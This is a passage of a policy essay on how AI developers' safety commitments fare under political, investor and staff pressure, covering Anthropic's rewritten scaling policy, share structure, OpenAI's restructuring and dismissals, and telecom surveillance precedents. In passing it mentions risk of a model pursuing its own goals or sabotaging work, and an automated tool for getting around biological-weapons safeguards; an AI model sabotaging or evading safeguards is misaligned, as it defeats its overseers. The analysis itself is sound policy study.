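If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total risk falls slightly, to 5%, even though the rival has ignored the pause. Stopping makes things worse only if it raises the careless developer's risk above 5.95%, perhaps because customers and researchers move to it or because nobody is left to invent better safeguards. So Anthropic has to show both that rivals would carry on and that its presence reduces their risk by more than its own models add.

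That is plausible at these figures, since the rival's risk would have to rise by only about a fifth. But if the careful developer's own models posed a 10% risk, the total risk would be 14.5%, and the pause would have to nearly triple the rival's risk to do more harm than good. The argument for continuing therefore gets weaker as a developer's own models become more dangerous, which is when a promise to pause would have applied.

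Karnofsky does not believe that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a one-sided pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. But in the earlier two-company game, a rival also gains when the other company holds back alone. The situation would be different if a competitor did not want a pause even with everyone else taking part. In that case, developers couldn't solve the problem by agreement, and only a government could.

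### The critics' reply

Many critics accepted that rivals would not follow, but were angry that Anthropic had let people believe it was bound by its policy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had described the policy as tying the company to the mast. Another wrote that people had chosen careers based on it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression. He said there was probably some truth in such stories, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

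A broader objection is that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever pausing looks unwise. This is correct, and it applies to every voluntary framework. The old promise could still make it harder to go ahead, because the company would have had to break it publicly. Williams and Freund make this point about the promise Anthropic gave up. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable but justifying the model's release will not provoke the same reaction.

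Others blamed Anthropic for helping to create the climate it complained about. One commenter argued that political will depends partly on what developers tell the public, so Anthropic should say openly that a pause is possible and desirable. Another pointed out that Amodei, and Karnofsky through marriage, stood to become billionaires when the company went public. Their financial stake is a good reason to distrust their judgment about whether a costly promise was worth keeping, though it doesn't show that their argument is wrong.

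In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. He asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would copy Anthropic's weaker promises but leave out the new reports.

Williams and Freund still ended up with a more favourable view of the change than they began with. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the third option because the second would have tempted the company to play down how much risk it was adding. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. But Anthropic sets the new goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and it needs an outside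 reviewer only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund would have liked firmer unilateral promises, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for the safety goals.

### Whether the Pentagon caused the rewrite

The new policy came out on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the two by their timing, and its headline placed the change "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign". An anonymous source familiar with the company told Duffy and Eadicicco that the policy and the ultimatum were unrelated. That denial is weak evidence on its own, but several other pieces of evidence support it.

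First, Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on this policy, wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. That puts the start of the rewrite in early 2025, months before the contract talks went wrong in the autumn. He has an interest in presenting the change as principled, but colleagues who had watched the work could have contradicted him.

Anthropic replaced its old requirements for future safeguards with a roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one of the roadmap's goals as set on 19 February, five days before the meeting with Hegseth. The ultimatum therefore did not prompt the rewrite, though the wider dispute still could have.

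The content of Anthropic's new framework is better evidence of whether the company rewrote it to placate the Pentagon. The framework did not change the two limits that the Pentagon wanted removed, so if Anthropic was trying to placate the department, it made a concession that the department had not asked for.

Another motive fits the timing better. Anthropic's models were approaching a demanding requirement, which gives a company a reason to change its policy whoever is in government. On 10 February Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of two thresholds for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was increasingly difficult. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already promised to publish a report on the risk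 of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for a model to cross the threshold, and it did so that same day. But two weeks later, the new policy replaced both thresholds with a single one at about the higher level.

Politics did influence the decision through the lack of federal regulation, which Anthropic had complained about. This differs from political risk, because nobody was threatening to punish Anthropic for keeping its promise. Karnofsky regarded the lack of regulation as old news by February and gave more weight to flaws in the policy's design.

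### Revisions before and after

Anthropic had been loosening parts of the policy since 2024, usually in smaller steps. In October 2024 it reviewed the policy's first year and found four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and designed one set of tests without the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk at most. It then relaxed two of the requirements it had missed, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the numerical safety margin. It argued, perhaps correctly, that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing.

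In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the third level of security so that it no longer had to protect models from sophisticated insiders, and it put that level into effect later the same month. It reasoned that the danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of weakening its promises without saying so. Anthropic did record both changes in its changelog, and it made both before the Pentagon dispute.

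Since February 2026 the revisions have gone in both directions.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic may pause even when no commitment requires it; clarifies the threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
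| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research; requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a risk report; guarantees the full report to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular staff |

The first of these responded to readers who thought Anthropic had ruled out pausing. The company added that it "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer, even outside the two situations it had listed, but it did not commit to one.

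The edits to the research threshold are more technical but matter more. The threshold is meant to identify when AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically. Version 3.1 specified that AI progress as a whole must double, and that doubling the output of researchers is not enough. Version 3.4 went further. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools doubled what researchers achieve but other sources of progress dried up, because models might simply keep improving at the same rate as before. This is a defensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means AI could be doing most of the work of building its successors before the stricter rules applied.

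Anthropic has met some of its new goals. By April it had launched the ambitious security research projects it had promised and finished a report on how keeping more user data could improve its safeguards. In October it reported meeting another goal almost three months early by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. The goal required the system to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme combined. These results give some support to Karnofsky's argument that achievable goals would motivate staff better than impossible ones, though Anthropic assessed the results itself.

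### How well developers keep voluntary promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how often developers keep their promises in a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies had signed eight commitments, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

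OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies scored lowest on protecting their models from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Because the researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero. The study is therefore a better measure of whether the public can check a promise than of whether companies have kept it. The two are closely related for voluntary promises, since nobody else is enforcing them.

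At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more signed later. In March 2026, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks, including Anthropic. At least eight of the 20 signatories had therefore published nothing comparable a year after the deadline.

Neither count tracks how frameworks change once they exist. The Midas Project runs a public tracker of edits to developers' safety policies, including unannounced ones. The tracker is useful for catching individual changes, but estimating how often political pressure leads to weaker rules would also require a record of the times a developer came under pressure and changed nothing, and policy pages rarely show those cases.

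### Calls for rules on pace

Williams and Freund said in March that if one developer can't safely slow down alone, the obvious remedy is a rule that covers all of them. They thought Anthropic was doing less to get stronger regulation than its own reasoning called for. Its leaders asked for more over the following months. In early June the company wrote that having the option to slow AI development would be good for the world (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). In September Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of development, and that the United States seek an understanding with China while keeping its export controls. Axios reported that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call.

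On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. It would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build the next one, and let the government block dangerous training. Amodei still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He wanted companies to keep building, but slowly enough to notice when something was going wrong.

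In OpenAI's own proposal the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They proposed measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied within days that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treated the two companies as wanting broadly the same thing, but they had not agreed on a measure of ability, which a law would need.

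David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. He had used the phrase about Anthropic since at least October 2025, so he was not responding to the plan's details. The charge still has some merit, because a company worth over a trillion dollars can afford auditors and evaluators far more easily than a start-up can. A speed limit imposed while Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead may also help them stay ahead.

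A wait between one very strong model and the next would constrain the leading developers most and would not affect a company two years behind. Anthropic's safety framework also recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary work. If the final rules applied to anyone training a modest model, or if the leaders could approve their own compliance, the accusation that the plan serves its sponsors would be much harder to answer. A rule that benefits its sponsors can still be a good one, just as airlines with good safety records gain when regulators ground airlines with bad ones.

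The accusation also puts developers in an awkward position. When Anthropic kept a unilateral promise, critics called it unrealistic, and when it dropped the promise and asked for a law, an official called that self-serving. When an administration rejects binding rules, the main alternative is voluntary rules, which competition weakens.

In its S-1, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators but treated the rest of the September plan as something the whole industry would have to do. It did not tell investors that it would slow down alone. The filing also said that using AI to speed up the development of better AI was central to the business, and warned that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Because misleading investors carries legal risk, the filing is a more reliable guide to the company's intentions than an essay, and it is consistent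 with the February rewrite. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company was also preparing a policy proposal on the speed of research, which again would be a recommendation to governments.

Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic delayed a model on its own. Along with his November essay, Amodei announced that the company would hold back its next model for six weeks so that researchers could strengthen its safeguards, including those against unauthorised hacking. He might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The framework did not clearly require the delay, and Anthropic still listed the July version as current on 2 December, so the company could reverse the decision without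 breaking a written promise.

Anthropic's motive for the pause is uncertain. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety campaigners who were once close allies. Officials may also have influenced the decision, since they were already reviewing unreleased models. Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares rose sharply that day.

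The delay also hindered Anthropic less than the kind of pause it once promised would have. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in general release. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could also have had to stop training if its safeguards were inadequate. A company that delays only the release can keep using the model internally to build the next one, which is the work Anthropic told investors it must not fall behind on.

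## Boards, trusts and staff as protection for safety lines

Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay without a shareholder vote and could cancel it the same way. Whether a limit survives pressure therefore depends partly on who can overrule the chief executive. In most companies, shareholders ultimately can. As Anthropic explained when describing why it had set up a trust, shareholders usually elect and remove the directors and can hold them to their legal duties, and companies often pay directors in stock. A director who defends an expensive safety limit therefore risks losing their seat. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to make directors less dependent on shareholders, OpenAI partly because two state governments insisted.

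### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, and the nonprofit's board kept control. In November 2023 the board used that control to dismiss Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and he returned within five days. Fortune (2024) reported that three directors who had focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats.

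Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the restructuring to that episode. Investors soon set deadlines for the change. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. SoftBank, which led a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

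In December 2024 OpenAI proposed moving its business into a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit would be a wealthy shareholder but no longer have control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charitable assets, so they could have gone to court to block the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the revised restructuring on 28 October. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had spent a year and a half investigating the original plan and then the revised one.

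The two states' conditions determine who has authority over safety at OpenAI:

- Only the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the head of that committee, had to be people who do not sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.
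- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025) forbids them to consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

Political pressure strengthened OpenAI's commitments in this case. Investors had made their money conditional on a conversion, and the first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general allowed the conversion, but the nonprofit kept its control and the safety committee kept its power over releases. Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI and former employees were campaigning against the plan, but only the attorneys general had to be satisfied before the deal could close.

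These powers matter only if someone uses them. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is arguably a counterexample, but the speed with which staff and investors reversed it supports his point. The conditions also allow most of the nonprofit's directors to sit on the company's board, so they would often be supervising themselves.

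It is also unclear whether the mission-only rule covers limits on what customers may do. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general defined safety and security issues to include everything the committee's members do and decide. The company's directors must ignore the money if the committee reviews a military contract, but could treat the contract as ordinary business if it doesn't. The new structure did not prevent OpenAI from accepting the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" term four months after the restructuring.

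### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce these duties, so someone who feared surveillance by Claude could not sue on that basis alone. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue need at least $2 million of stock, or 2% of the shares if that is less. Courts will accept almost any balance that informed and disinterested directors strike, so the status protects directors whether they keep a costly safety limit or drop it.

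The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more influence, because it chooses people. It owns a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. There are five seats, one of them empty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees:

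- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Fontaine and Stubbs might be well placed to judge a dispute with the Pentagon, but it isn't clear from their backgrounds which side they would take.

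The trustees have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy, according to the S-1 as described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise, and they can replace directors who ignore the advice. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders can't check what else the trustees may do or how they could be removed.

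The founders' power comes from the Class F share, which Anthropic created for the November share offering. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it. The share has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Public buyers of Class A shares split the other 49.9%. Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Amazon, Google and other business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

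The founders' share of the votes is much larger than their share of the company, and the gap will probably grow. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, so together they own roughly 9% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them together with less than 2% of the company but still most of the votes. The Class F share lapses only after the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

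Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes on only a few specified matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust only if employees vote with them, so these votes could still be decisive. If enough founders leave, he expects the trust to run the company.

Many investors accept founders' control. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Investors may be warier of Anthropic's public benefit status. Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* that this status might lead some to discount the stock, especially after the Pentagon dispute drew attention to it.

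Anthropic's leaders refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and kept the two limits without the protection of the trust's majority or the Class F share. The founders had no extra votes then, and the directors chosen by the trust became a majority only in April, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Neither protection has yet faced a comparable test.

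### A hypothetical vote

Suppose a future government threatens Anthropic with new export controls unless it drops its limit on mass surveillance of Americans. The share price falls, and a group of funds proposes a shareholder resolution to drop the limit. The table shows the outcome under different assumptions about how shareholders vote. Class A includes the founders' own Class A shares.

| Class A votes in favour | Class F share | All votes in favour | Result |
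|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Against | 44.9% | Fails |
| 90% | Founders deadlock | 90% | Passes |
| 10% | In favour | 55.1% | Passes |

If the founders oppose the resolution, it fails even when nine-tenths of the Class A votes support it, and the founders drop the limit against the wishes of almost every other shareholder. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, and the funds win. Such a deadlock requires a founder to abstain or leave, because seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority.

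Even a successful resolution would probably be only advisory, because the directors of a Delaware company manage its business. The limit is more likely to end because the chief executive decides to drop it. The company has not promised board approval for the usage policy, as it has for the safety framework. The directors could still object, and might reverse the decision or replace the chief executive.

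In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board with seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. One of those four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break ties. If the offering left the vacancy and the tie-breaking rule in place, Amodei and the two other directors chosen by shareholders could outvote the trust's appointees even if all three voted together.

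The trust could then fill the seat, making the vote four to three for keeping the limit. The founders would need the employees' help to overrule the trust. If enough employees refused, the limit would survive, provided the trustees had chosen directors who cared about it and had acted before the new policy took effect. A government contract signed in the meantime might be hard to undo.

### Pressure from outside the company

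All of these devices protect best against pressure from shareholders. An investor who wants Anthropic to settle with the government can no longer hope to replace the directors, and directors who are allowed to weigh the public interest have less to fear from a lawsuit. The company's backers can still lobby its executives in private, as they could in March 2026, but an executive who refuses them now has little to fear from a shareholder vote.

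Shareholders with little voting power can still refuse to buy more shares. Anthropic has promised to spend far more on computing than it has in cash, so it may need them to invest again. Google and Amazon hold mostly non-voting stock, but they supply chips and data centres that Anthropic could not quickly replace. If either feared losing its own government work, it could use those supply contracts to pressure Anthropic.

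A government can bypass corporate voting. No combination of share classes could have stopped the Pentagon from ending its contract, the Commerce Department from restricting two models, or the Federal Trade Commission from opening an inquiry. In the earlier model, C, L and q are the same whoever controls the company. Control affects only who decides how to respond and how much that person minds a falling share price.

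Concentrated control may even make a government's task easier, because the government has to persuade only four founders, each with a lot to lose. At the offer price, 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. The founders' charitable pledges reduce what they would personally lose in a collapse, but a founder who cares about charity may dislike losing the pledged money just as much.

OpenAI's mission-only rule might help directors resist a government that threatens the company's profits. Such a threat relies on directors weighing profits, and directors who are legally forbidden to do so can credibly reply that it gives them no reason to change their position. This works for a modest threat, such as a lost contract. If the threat is large enough to ruin the company, directors could conclude in good faith that conceding serves the mission, because a bankrupt developer can't make AI safer.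 A state attorney general could challenge that reasoning but could not make the federal government withdraw the threat.

State oversight carries its own political risk, because the attorneys general in both states are elected and their successors may have different priorities. An official who can insist that a company put safety first will also have opinions about what safety requires. For now, the published conditions limit that power fairly well, because they cover governance and leave the rules for each model to the company.

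### Founders who change their minds

Protection from shareholders helps safety only if the protected people want to keep the limit. Founders with a majority of the votes can drop it over everyone else's objections, as the last row of the table shows. They may come to think the limit was a mistake, tire of fighting the government, or see an opportunity they didn't have when they made the promise.

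Other developers provide some evidence of this. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, which exempted American national security agencies from its ban on military use. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent company, which removed its list of banned applications in 2025. Musk's xAI was the first of Anthropic's rivals to accept the Pentagon's terms for classified work. None of these companies risked a shareholder revolt by keeping stricter limits, so investors' votes can't explain why they loosened them. These cases suggest that a founder's own views matter more than the founder's votes. Anthropic's founders held out with less formal control than the founders of these companies have. Three cases are too few to show that founder control makes limits weaker.

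Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework in February 2026 supports the same conclusion. Its leaders dropped the promise to pause because they had concluded that it was unwise. Shareholders did not need to force them, and a Class F share would not have stopped them. The decision may have been right, but a structure that lets founders make such corrections also lets them abandon promises they should keep.

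Founders' defenders can reply that control by public shareholders would be worse. Those shareholders can sell within seconds and have no particular duty to consider people outside the company, whereas the founders have spent years arguing that AI is dangerous. Trusting seven people on that basis is reasonable, but becomes less so as they leave, become richer or disagree. Relying on founders also makes it harder to answer the Pentagon's supporters, who object that the public cannot vote on a private company's usage policy, and owning Anthropic's shares would not give the public much say either.

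Anthropic's trust could deal with part of this problem by appointing directors who will question the founders. Its independence would be easier to assess if the company published the trust agreement and promptly filled vacant seats.

### Employees

An AI developer depends on a small number of researchers who can easily find work elsewhere. The risk that they leave is a large part of R, what the developer loses by conceding. Unlike a board seat, the threat of leaving gives them power over founders as well as shareholders. At OpenAI in 2023, employees used that threat against the board to bring Altman back. Many of them were about to sell shares at a high price, and the board had hardly explained why it fired him. Staff pressure therefore protects a safety limit only while most of the staff want to keep it.

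Resignations can also remove the people most likely to object. About half of OpenAI's safety-focused employees left in the few months up to August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Jan Leike, who had jointly led its work on controlling highly capable AI, said safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. Departures like his deprived OpenAI of expertise and helped a competitor, but also left fewer people inside to oppose the next change.

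Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who resigned, described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish work on the risks of advanced AI. He said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was suitable to publish. This is one of the few accounts of a developer's political concerns affecting its research, and it comes from a critic. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

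Disclosure can produce faster results than resignation. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Within days the company apologised and released former employees from the promise. The practice was embarrassing, easy to explain and easy to abandon. A contract with a defense ministry has none of these features, and a letter from Google's employees failed to stop the company's Pentagon deal.

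Going public gives Anthropic's employees more freedom to leave, because their shares will be easier to sell. But those who stay will see the cost of a political dispute in the share price every day, and some may come to prefer a less outspoken chief executive.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not say what the information was or who had received it.

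The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests".

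OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. An AI developer has good reason to enforce confidentiality rules. Its secrets may include ways around its own safeguards, and an employee who removes details that look sensitive could still leave in something useful to an attacker.

Both accounts may be partly true. The researchers could have broken a written rule while doing what they thought their jobs required, and OpenAI could have enforced the rule more strictly because their work was inconvenient. An outsider would need to see the rule and the material they shared to judge this, and to know whether OpenAI had dismissed employees who, for commercial reasons, shared similar information.

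The case is weak evidence of political or investor pressure. Neither side has said that an official or an investor asked for the dismissals, and Balesni's accusation concerns the company's own interests. OpenAI did have reasons to be careful in what it told outsiders about the break-in, since state attorneys general were asking questions and it had been preparing to sell shares to the public. But those reasons would explain why it might tighten its rules generally as well as they would explain why it might want to get rid of three people. METR had also published a detailed report on the incident in late August, so the dismissals could not have kept METR's findings secret.

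OpenAI and its critics have disagreed before about why someone had to leave. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and had earlier upset managers by warning the board about poor security. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plans for erotic content. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. Each case may have a separate explanation, but a researcher deciding whether to raise a concern will probably notice the pattern.

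The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors. If employees are afraid to talk to those monitors, the monitors will learn mainly what management chooses to show them. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with the power to act, but it does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

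## Telecoms and encryption companies under state pressure

Governments pressed technology companies to drop limits long before AI developers existed. These companies ran telephone networks and email services or sold encryption, and most of their limits concerned customers' data. They usually could not disclose what the government wanted, so much of the evidence comes from leaks, lawsuits and documents declassified years later.

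### Qwest's refusal

Joseph Nacchio ran Qwest, a large telephone company in Denver. On 27 February 2001 he went to National Security Agency (NSA) headquarters to discuss a $100 million project. He said the agency also raised a second matter, which he thought was illegal and repeatedly refused to go along with, according to a Rocky Mountain News story reproduced in Infowarrior's *Documents*. The government blacked out that matter throughout the court papers. Nacchio's lawyer had said in 2006 that the agency wanted customers' phone records without a warrant.

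In July 2001 the NSA gave the contract to other companies, which Nacchio claimed was punishment. The Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged* put the lost contract at $200 million, and ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* reported his claim that other federal agencies had also denied Qwest work. If he was right, this was retaliation, because the penalty went well beyond the request he had refused.

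There are good reasons to doubt Nacchio's claim, which he made while defending himself against charges of insider trading. He had sold Qwest shares in early 2001, shortly before the price collapsed, and wanted to show that secret government work had made him optimistic. The figures give this little support. McConnell's appeal court opinion, *United States v. Nacchio*, records that Qwest had told investors to expect at least $21.3 billion of revenue in 2001, and that its analysts feared a shortfall of $900 million. Even if Qwest had earned the whole $200 million that year, the money would have covered less than a quarter of the shortfall, though Nacchio may have been counting on other secret contracts too.

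Qwest also got some of the work, as one of more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the group that won the July contract, according to a prosecution filing discussed in emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio*, a post on a national security blog. The dates are also inconsistent. In 2006 Nacchio's lawyer told reporters that the request came after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Fox News reported. A refusal that autumn could not have lost Qwest a contract that the NSA had awarded in July, unless the agency had also made an earlier request.

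The best evidence for Nacchio's account is a government memo that the public has never seen. His lawyers told the court that it summarised interviews with the agency's lawyers and confirmed that Qwest had lost agency work "as a direct result of Mr. Nacchio's refusal". The government disavowed that statement after the defence pointed it out, according to the defence filing quoted in emptywheel's *The Prosecutors’ Response to Nacchio*. The lead prosecutor later called Nacchio's account "a lie".

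No court decided who was right. The trial judge excluded the classified evidence, and the Tenth Circuit (2008) agreed that the evidence, even if all true, was no defence, because an executive who has both good and bad secret news must not trade on either. The same ruling ordered a new trial on other grounds, but the full court later restored the conviction. Nacchio did not testify. Boulder Weekly reported that his lawyers thought cross-examination was too risky, and that the judge would not have let him describe the alleged retaliation anyway. In a separate civil case, the director of national intelligence tried to block evidence about the contracts as a state secret, according to Fierce Network.

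The evidence that Qwest refused is stronger than the evidence that the government punished it. USA Today's 2006 report, which Daily Kos reposted, cited several sources who said Qwest's lawyers had asked the NSA to take its proposal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that approves national security wiretaps. The agency declined, and one source said it had explained that the court "might not agree with them". There is less evidence from the government's side, but an official told the New York Times that the agency had meant to single out only foreigners on Qwest's network. Emptywheel (2007) presents this remark alongside the prosecutor's. Qwest may therefore have turned down something narrower than Nacchio believed.

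### The carriers that cooperated

Other carriers helped the NSA after the September 2001 attacks, when President George W. Bush authorised it to collect communications without the warrants that the law normally required. The agency first wrote to telecoms companies asking for help on 16 October 2001, according to emptywheel's (2013) notes on a leaked draft, the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *NSA IG Report* (2009). The notes also quote General Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, as saying that American electronic intelligence would be "irrevocably damaged" if the companies ended the relationship. Companies this important to the agency could have insisted on a court order, but as far as is publicly known, the main ones did not.

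No threat against the phone carriers has come to light. The government officially asked for their help soon after the September 11 attacks, which killed almost 3,000 people, and assured them that the president had approved the surveillance programme. The carriers also had government contracts and may have cooperated partly to keep them. The evidence of cooperation varies by company. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, produced internal documents about a room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic. USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had handed over phone records, but Verizon and BellSouth denied it, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that either had a contract with the NSA.

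Customers sued the telecom companies, and the courts consolidated 33 of the lawsuits, according to the Associated Press (2011). Damages could have been enormous, because federal law sets a minimum payment for each person whose communications a company unlawfully discloses. In July 2008 Congress granted the companies retroactive immunity. The Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* describes how the Senate added immunity to a surveillance bill and the House responded with a version that left it out, but later agreed to include it.

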